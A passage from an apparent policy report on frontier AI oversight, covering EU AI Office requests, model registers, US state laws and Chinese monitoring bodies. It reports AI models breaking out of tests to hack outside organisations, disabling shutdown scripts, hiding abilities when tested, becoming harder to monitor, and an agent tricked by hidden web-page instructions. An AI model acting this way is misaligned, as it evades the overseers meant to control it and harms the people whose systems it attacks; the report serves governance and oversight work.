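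### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

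On 1 September the Commission announced that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). It did not name them, but MLex reports that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes two sets of questions. One, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. The other went to selected developers of the most advanced models and asked:

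- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by other AI systems;
- what access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Some leading developers received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Before enforcement began, Christoph warned against waiting for a scandal and suggested asking every signatory of the Code how it was meeting its commitments. The Office came fairly close to doing this. Its questions about outside evaluators were well chosen, because the answers could lead it to test results it did not have to produce itself.

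In October the AI Office turned to specific incidents. According to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic on or shortly before 9 October. It asked OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the Office had judged them insufficient.

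Uuk, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, reports that by late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, a trend AISI documented in December.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, who replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. If investigations open on that schedule, they will start four to six months after the companies disclosed the attacks.

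That would be quick for the EU. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months after the law's duties took effect, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

These requests are the only enforcement steps on the public record so far. The Commission does not appear to have announced any designations, evaluations under Article 92 or fines. Its August announcement mentions a list of more than 180 organisations that signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, but no list of models with systemic risk.

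### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Both companies could argue that the Act does not apply to the July incidents, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the exemption puts testing outside the Act.

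The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the Commission could reasonably argue that a model that hacks another organisation has clearly reached the real world. However, the Act's definition of real-world testing seems to describe trials that a company plans, and an escape is unplanned.

A stronger argument is that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little purpose if everything before launch were exempt. According to Stanciuc's article, people familiar with the matter similarly think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

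If the exemption covers such incidents, developers could refuse to answer questions about a model's behaviour until they sell it. The Office would then have to rely on them to volunteer information about the period before sale, when AISI thinks risks increasingly emerge. A ruling for the Commission would give it a firmer basis for asking how companies use their models internally.

### Did the Office see the strongest models of 2026 before release?

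As far as public evidence shows, the AI Office did not see Mythos 5 in time. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026. When a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, replied that access to models would become mandatory in August "where necessary". According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Anthropic had by then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

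Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a limited number of approved partners in June. ENISA did not get access until September, when a Commission spokesman confirmed that the agency was testing the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) highlighted the delay in its headline. US export controls in June might explain 19 days of the delay, but not the full three months. Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 when the Commission confirmed the access on 10 September, so ENISA was not testing the company's latest model.

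The spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", and the Commission had been negotiating for access. By then the Commission had had the power to demand models for more than five weeks, but nothing suggests that it did so. The power might not have helped much anyway, because the Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, and releasing a model to a few approved partners may not have counted as putting it on the market.

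It is less clear when ENISA received GPT-6 Astra. The spokesman said on 10 September, a week after OpenAI released the model, that ENISA had already received it. ENISA may therefore have had it before the launch or only a few days after. The Commission has given only this general statement, which is even less precise than the British government's about AISI.

ENISA's access to a model does not give the AI Office the same access. ENISA supports the Commission department to which the Office belongs, so its results may reach the Office. But ENISA's expertise is in cybersecurity, and its tests would probably not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would resist human control, two risks the Office has to monitor. There is no public sign that the Office itself tested any of the year's strongest models before release.

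### Is the Office too small?

Before enforcement began, Christoph wrote in Lawfare that the Office was already "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and that too few outside experts were qualified to assess frontier models. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

The published staff numbers are hard to reconcile. In her reply to Parliament, Virkkunen gave a total of more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, where most have technical backgrounds. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, with about 40 more posts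 expected in 2027.

On 31 July, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may be the same posts as the 40 expected in 2027. If so, most of the new team had not started work when enforcement began.

Filling all 40 posts would bring the two units to about 111 people by the end of 2027. To reach the number Pour Demain recommends, they would then need 49 more by 2030, or about 16 a year, a pace that looks achievable. But this count is generous, because the compliance unit also works on other parts of the Act, and recent amendments gave the Office more AI systems to supervise. The safety unit alone has about a quarter of the staff that Pour Demain recommends.

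The criticism is more convincing for testing than for paperwork. With its present staff, the Office questioned more than 30 companies within a month of gaining its powers and pursued two of them further. Evaluating models takes far more people. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, even though it has no law to enforce. A unit of about 40 could not have examined all five models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched in September 2026 alone for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks while also reading companies' reports and preparing legal cases.

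## What would a register of frontier models tell a government?

A model register is an official list of models or developers, with facts that developers must file and keep up to date. The EU's planned list of models with systemic risk is a simple example. A government with a fuller register would know who has built a large model, how large it is and when it was released to the public. It would know much less about what the model can do, and almost nothing about how the company uses it internally. No government has a register of frontier models as detailed as the ones researchers have proposed. China comes closest. The United States dropped a similar plan in January 2025, and New York will start a register of developers on 1 January 2027.

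### Two proposals

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly pointed out that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. They proposed compulsory registration, which governments already require of corporations, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

The most forceful part of their plan is a ban on using unregistered models, which would apply to companies, individuals and government agencies as well as developers. If a developer filed misleading figures, the government could remove its model from the register, and every customer would then have to stop using it. A large developer might be able to afford a fine, but not the loss of all its lawful customers.

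McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out a more detailed design, with Hadfield as a co-author.

| | Hadfield and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developers of models near or slightly above GPT-4's level | Developers of models that cross any of several thresholds |
| What they file | Size, training methods, training data, known capabilities | Company details, size, compute, data, outline of the architecture, hardware, security, openness, the developer's own test results, uses, monitoring after release |
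| When | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | Before public release, with a check twice a year |
| Who may see it | Government, under a duty of confidentiality | Approved officials; the public can check only whether a model is registered |
| Penalty | "Substantial", and at least removal from the register | A share of annual turnover or a daily fine; fines for customers that use unregistered models |

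In the second design, a developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute;
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data;
- at least 10¹² active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token;
- at least 10²³ operations, if the model was trained mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has proved able to make such work easier.

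The last condition matters for efficient models such as DeepSeek's V3, which falls well below the first three and is also below the EU's compute threshold. V3 would probably have to be registered only if somebody had shown that it made, say, cyberattacks easier, so registering models like this depends on testing.

Neither proposal requires registration before training. McKernon and colleagues accepted that a model could cause harm before release, for example if its developer loses control of it in a test, but they thought earlier registration would create a lot of paperwork for models that might never reach the public. That argument looks weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed, in July 2026, break-ins that happened during tests.

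### How a register differs from a licence and a test

A government that only keeps a register has to accept any complete and honest entry, even for a model it considers dangerous. Licensing would let it decide in advance whether a product or company meets a standard, and refuse a licence if it doesn't. Registration collects facts that the developer already has, while testing a model produces new information about its behaviour.

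McKernon and colleagues recommend against attaching standards or licence conditions to a register, because in 2024 the science of evaluation was too immature to show which tests a model should have to pass to count as safe. They would ask developers to report the results of any tests already run, but would not require particular tests.

The 2023 plan is closer to a licence. If officials can remove a model from the register for "inadequate" disclosure, and removal makes the model illegal to use, they can ban a model by interpreting "inadequate" broadly. A law could reduce this danger by listing exactly what a developer must file and allowing an appeal.

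### China's filings

China's system began with rules on recommendation algorithms, announced in 2021 and extended in 2022 and 2023. McKernon and colleagues explain that the system covers algorithms that generate content or have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Within ten days of launch, the provider must file basic information such as its name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment.

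Interim measures that took effect on 15 August 2023 set a stricter process for generative AI services. A provider whose service is open to the public and could influence opinion must also carry out a security assessment. A technical standard from February 2024 calls for checks on the sources of training data and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on risks such as prohibited political content and discrimination. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 registered generative services at the end of 2024 and 346 at the end of March 2025, and the total has grown since.

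The state learns from these filings which company runs each public service, what the service is for and how reliably it avoids prohibited content. It learns less about frontier models because the rules have no compute threshold, so a modest public chatbot may need a filing while a far more powerful model that a company uses only internally does not. This fits what McKernon and colleagues describe as the system's main purpose, which is to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion and prevent social disruption.

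### The American reporting rule

The US executive order of October 2023 targeted frontier models much more directly. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report their current and planned training, how they protected it, who owned the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

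The order also covered owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would need 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would need 29 days. Officials would therefore have known where somebody could train a reportable model before anyone started training one.

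In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have reported their covered activities for the quarter and any they planned for the next six months, then had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. McKernon and colleagues considered quarterly reports too burdensome and unlikely to add much about safety. But the six-month outlook would have given officials advance warning, which a register of finished models cannot provide.

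Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. McKernon and colleagues knew of no model above the threshold in September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the first was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The United States therefore gave up the reports just as the models they were meant to cover began to appear. The reporting duty rested on an executive order, so the new president could end it by signing another.

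### California and New York

The states have since filled part of the gap. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* became law on 27 March 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

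Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Register of developers | None | Large developers file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services; they renew it every two years, or sooner if the facts change |
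| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | The same New York office, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, within 24 hours |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The New York office, every three months or on a schedule it accepts |
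| Safety framework and report on each new model | Company's website | Company's website |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |

New York registers companies. A developer's statement must give its name, offices, main owners and three contacts, but it need not list any models. The office will publish the names of the companies that file. The daily penalty for not filing adds up to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company in this group. Most developers will probably file anyway, because the form is easy and failing to file would be embarrassing.

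California does not require developers to identify themselves even this much. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices the state still has to make. Both laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover, but neither explicitly requires developers to report how much they used. New York's office could add this requirement, since it is allowed to write rules that require more information.

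Incident reports may be the most useful filings, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the harm is catastrophic, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer can also count, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the attack by OpenAI's models. New York's definition is the same, so its shorter deadline would not have helped.

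Officials also have little means of checking what they receive. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement in California depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A third state law, in Illinois, goes further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The think tank Reason Foundation worries in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that companies may file quarterly summaries that nobody analyses. Both problems are real, but analysis is probably the better place to start, because officials who compare each filing with the last may notice what needs checking.

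Congress could still override these laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### An invented register entry

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, finishes training a model on 15 March and starts using it internally on 1 April. It registers the model on 20 August, under the 2024 design, and releases it on 1 September. Its entry might look like this:

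| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield Inc.; registered address; emergency telephone number |
| Model and status | Larkfield 4.0; release planned for 1 September |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters, of which 300 billion are active |
| Training data | 60 trillion tokens of web pages, licensed books and synthetic text |
| Training compute | 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Openness | Weights not published |
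| Security | Outline of the measures that protect the weights |
| Developer's own tests | Solved 62% of an in-house set of cyber tasks |
| Main uses | Writing software; general assistance |
| Monitoring after release | Automated filters; staff review serious alerts within a day |

The main training run took 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹³) = 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, and fine-tuning took another 2.2 × 10²⁵. Larkfield has to register only because the model meets the compute threshold. It is below the thresholds for data and active parameters.

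An official can see from this entry who is responsible for the model, how large it is and when it will be released to the public. If the model attacks a hospital's network in October, the official knows whom to call. A testing institute could also use the register to decide which models to ask for, and it would be easier to count the models the institute had missed. Nobody can do that count reliably for AISI in autumn 2026.

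The entry is much less informative about what the model can do. The 62% comes from Larkfield's own tasks, so an official cannot compare it with another company's score or tell how hard the tasks were. If Larkfield never tested whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen, the entry contains nothing about that. The design also does not cover internal use, so officials would learn nothing about the 20 weeks Larkfield used the model before registering it.

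A register could also miss important updates. To limit paperwork, McKernon and colleagues would let developers group versions into families and file a full new entry only when a version exceeds the family's best by a set margin, such as 20%. If Larkfield spent another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on an October version, compute would rise by about 15%, and the company might have to file only the new version's name. Yet AISI's tests of Mythos Preview showed that an update can make a model much more capable. The design has a separate rule for dangerous capabilities that would require a full entry after a jump like that, but only if Larkfield had tested for those capabilities.

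### Do compute thresholds age too quickly?

Critics of SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, warned that a fixed threshold would eventually cover routine development while missing smaller models trained more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If the largest training runs grew fourfold every year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be one-sixteenth the size of the largest run in two years.

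In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that training compute is also becoming a worse measure of a model's capability. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which performed better when it spent longer "thinking" before it answered. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. AISI later found that models did much better on cyber tasks when they could use more computing power during the test, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument.

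Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and its synthetic training text took another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate, it would exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ only if both were counted.

These are serious objections to using compute to decide which models are dangerous. They matter less for a register, because including a harmless model by mistake only creates some paperwork for its developer. A government can therefore set the threshold low and add other criteria for inclusion, as McKernon and colleagues do with their condition for high-risk fields. It would still need to update the threshold. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt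 them, and the Reason Foundation is unsure whether it will.

### Would a register leak secrets?

A register with full details of every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. McKernon and colleagues say the facts that could help a thief or an attacker include data-centre locations, the names of people with access to models, details of algorithms and results of dangerous-capability tests. They would keep nearly all of this confidential and secure the register against physical and online attacks. Under the 2023 plan, developers would never hand over the models or the training data.

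Security can fail, so the safest approach is to collect less. The developer's name, the model's size and its release date would be of little use to a thief, and officials could use them to answer the questions a register is best suited to. Architecture is more sensitive, and most officials would probably have little use for it. A government could leave it out of the register and ask for it when an investigation required it.

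Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government is using what it collects. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 and 2028. That is a reasonable compromise. However, if only two or three incidents occur in a year, the totals will either identify the company involved or contain very little information.

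### Does registration lead to licensing?

People who oppose licensing have reason to be suspicious of a register. McKernon and colleagues write that theirs is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, limits on who may use a model and compulsory off-switches among the policies it could support. Hadfield and colleagues openly describe registration as a foundation for licensing.

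China's experience supports them. Its rules describe a filing, but in practice companies generally wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch a public generative AI service. California is also moving beyond disclosure. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom's September 2026 order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

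However, the filings probably did not cause this change. According to LAist, Newsom acted amid alarm about AI systems that had gone out of control. The federal government had no register when it made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit a release. Governments seem to move towards licensing when a model frightens them, whether or not they have a register. If they will do so anyway, it is better that they already know which companies and models the rules would affect.

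### Should rules cover companies or models?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply regulation at the level of the developer. Their illustrative rules would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Ball later worked at the White House and has since joined OpenAI.

Their best argument is that many risks do not come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to detect a saboteur on its staff, or combine several small models into a dangerous system. Regulators could ask about all of these under a company-based law. Such a law would also not need to define when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company would report major new capabilities at regular intervals and before any especially risky decision.

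A company could try to avoid such a law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that the attempt would be obvious. Their answer is weaker for small companies with dangerous models. They concede that company-based rules might not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the frontier, and suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure.

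The American state laws already mix the two approaches. They apply to developers that train a large model, but the safety framework they require must cover the company's practices as well as its models. Under their revenue test, a laboratory that spent $3 billion on research and sold nothing would escape the duties of a large developer in both states, a gap that a spending test would close.

A register can list both companies and models. New York could keep its list of companies and require each one to add its models, with their sizes and release dates. Officials could use the company entries to find whom to question about security and internal use, and the model entries to connect an incident to a particular system. New York's office may already have the power to do this through its rules, without a new law.

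## How do the Chinese state and its affiliated bodies monitor frontier AI risk?

The filings that Chinese regulators collect on public AI services contain little about dangerous capabilities. Regulators depend mostly on other bodies for that information, and few of these can make a developer hand anything over. State-backed laboratories test models that are already public, and a standards committee updates a framework of known risks every year. Concordia AI, an organisation outside the state, probably publishes the fullest data on trends.

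Concordia also writes AI Safety in China, a newsletter that provides much of the English-language evidence on this subject. Concordia's staff take part in some of the work they report on, so Chinese official documents, where they exist, are a valuable check on the newsletter's reporting.

### The bodies and their ties to the state

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The CAC also oversees the emergency response team CNCERT and guides the standards committee TC260. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs a national database of software vulnerabilities and has its own think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

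| Body | Tie to the state | What it watches | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Central regulator | Public AI services | Rules; lists of registered services |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and security ministry | Threats to national security | Occasional public guidance |
| CNCERT | Emergency response team under the CAC | Cyberattacks and software flaws | Alerts and guidance |
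| TC260 | Standards committee guided by the CAC | Known and emerging AI risks | AI Safety Governance Framework; standards |
| CAICT | Think tank under MIIT | Models and agents, through its own tests | Mostly anonymous test results; reports |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institute | Frontier risks, through its own tests | Risk framework; technical reports |
| CnAISDA | Coalition with government support | No testing of its own | Joint commitments |
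| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise | Models from 15 developers | Risk monitoring platform; newsletter |

Some people work across several of these bodies. In March 2026 TC260 set up an AI safety working group led by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The group's vice-chairs include officials from CNCERT and CAICT. Concordia reported in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China) that it has since joined the group. People who test models can therefore influence national standards directly, but Concordia's membership does not make its findings official government findings.

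### How the OpenClaw warnings spread

OpenClaw is open-source agent software that users install and connect to a language model, which then carries out tasks for them, such as reading web pages and handling files. It spread rapidly in China in early 2026.

MIIT's vulnerability database issued the first official warning on 5 February, about "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of OpenClaw. In mid-March CNCERT published a broader alert. It warned that attackers could hide instructions in a web page to trick OpenClaw into leaking data, that it could misunderstand what a user wanted, and that some plugins were malicious. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the software's lobster mascot, which warned that OpenClaw could also spread misinformation.

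The March warnings reached far more people than most security notices do. According to AI Safety in China, users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's alert more than 100,000 times on the messaging service WeChat, and the topic "safe lobster farming manual" passed a million views on the social network RedNote. These figures don't measure how many users changed their settings or removed the software.

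The warning that caught the public's attention came more than a month after the first one, but the technical follow-up then came fairly quickly. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, TC260 drafted a guide to installing and removing the software safely, and an industry alliance tested cloud providers' security. TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents in general, which describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Six of the standards are priorities for the next one to two years, which is a long time given that the software became popular within weeks.

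OpenClaw's code was public, so officials could examine it without anyone's permission. The episode is good evidence that Chinese agencies can spot a flaw in a popular product and tell millions of people about it. It is much weaker evidence that they can detect risks in frontier models, whose most worrying abilities may first appear inside a company.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. Version 2.0, from September 2025, introduced five risk levels, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches. Unlike under the American and European compute thresholds, a modest model that controls a power grid could rank above a stronger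 one that writes advertisements.

The Carnegie Endowment described version 2.0 as non-binding but said it might preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a political explanation for the yearly updates: the CAC has not rushed to make new binding laws since its generative AI rules and keeps its influence through TC260's work.

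Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework replaced version 2.0 on 14 September 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guided the drafting and its data and technology centre took part, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the changes in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview republished by a Hangzhou news site. The first version focused on flaws in AI systems and risks from their use, and the second added wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics. The third pays more attention to agents, because their online actions can now cause harm in the physical world. Wen called the framework a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to, although it is not law.

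TC260 discusses loss of control directly in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee writes in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether this will outpace their ability to foresee and control it. It also describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities when they recognised that they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score.

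The last case closely resembles the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. If the committee was referring to those, it got new evidence into an official document in about two months, which is quick for a standards body. But TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports, and it might have had much less to describe if it had relied on Chinese tests alone.

### AI in emergency planning

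In February 2025, China's central government issued a national emergency response plan that mentions AI safety alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. That September, TC260 published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, which barely address frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. China also added a clause on AI when it revised its Cybersecurity Law.

Framework 3.0 calls for a fuller system of laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. The OpenClaw alerts suggest that the warning part already works for ordinary software. It is less clear who would act if a developer lost control of a model. Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that the State Council, China's cabinet, should get explicit authority, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies.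 His proposal suggests that existing law does not clearly give the cabinet that power.

### What Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT test

Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its frontier risk framework with Concordia in 2025. For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at a level that nobody should tolerate. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where its developer can release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control the release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development, its use or both.

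The laboratory's first assessment covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Every recent frontier model tested was in the green or yellow zone. In February 2026, the laboratory updated its assessment of five of these areas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. The new version has harder cyberattack scenarios and tests whether one language model can persuade another. It also examines "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools.

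These are much the same risks that AISI studies, but the laboratory has no regulatory power, so it cannot enforce its own red lines. Its results can also go out of date quickly. In PACEbench, a cyberattack test that the laboratory built with two other institutions, seven frontier models managed some simple tasks but did badly on networks of several machines. None got past a real defence such as a web application firewall. AI Safety in China reported in late 2025 that the researchers therefore saw no significant threat from current models. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. That network had no active defenders, so the two results do not strictly conflict, but a Chinese official who relied on PACEbench would have had a badly outdated picture of how well models can attack networks.

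CAICT has focused more on the everyday failures that businesses and regulators face. In November 2025 it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". People without expertise who asked for attack code got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards.

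The same month, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technical maturity. It gave loss of control "medium-low" priority because the harm, though very severe, seemed unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring of the risk. A body that ranks risks this way may start collecting data too late if it waits until a severe risk looks likely. CAICT did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, although its president, Yu Xiaohui, had earlier stressed the importance of these risks.

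CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, adds tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, along with tests of agents and of AI in industries such as energy. But AI Safety in China points out that CAICT's tests for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks. The first-quarter results covered agents that run on personal devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse an unsafe task.

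CAICT acknowledged in the preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that testing is getting harder. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which is also state-linked, is working on the problem too and has published a benchmark for frontier risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark.

### Is CnAISDA China's version of AISI?

Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, presenting it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes elsewhere. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Chinese name puts "development" before "safety" and uses "research network", a more accurate description than "association".

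*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. It found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions. CnAISDA did not appear to be structured to test frontier models domestically, though several of its members already did so. By making the body a coalition, the government avoided choosing one of those members as the national institute. CnAISDA's leaders credibly claimed government support, but the exact relationship was unclear.

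That finding seems to hold in December 2026. At a meeting CnAISDA hosted in Shanghai in July 2025, CAICT and other members released a set of AI safety commitments for companies. According to 汪 (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, CAICT was to follow up with the signatories through disclosure and test verification, so the testing went to a member. The main Chinese evaluations published since then carry the names of CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other individual institutions, and there is no public sign of a testing team at CnAISDA itself.

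A foreign government that wants to compare test results with China would therefore do better to approach CAICT or the laboratory, although CnAISDA may be an easier first contact. Zhou Bowen has suggested that countries explore ways to recognise each other's evaluation results.

### Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia launched its platform in late 2025 with a report on that year's third quarter. The first version covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The platform was the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

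Concordia uses test results to give each model a capability score and a safety score. The safety tests measure, for example, how often a model refuses harmful requests. Concordia combines the two scores in a risk index that rises with capability and falls with safety, so a very capable model with strong safeguards can have a low index.

A simplified index, which is not Concordia's own formula, would multiply capability by the shortfall in safety:

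risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

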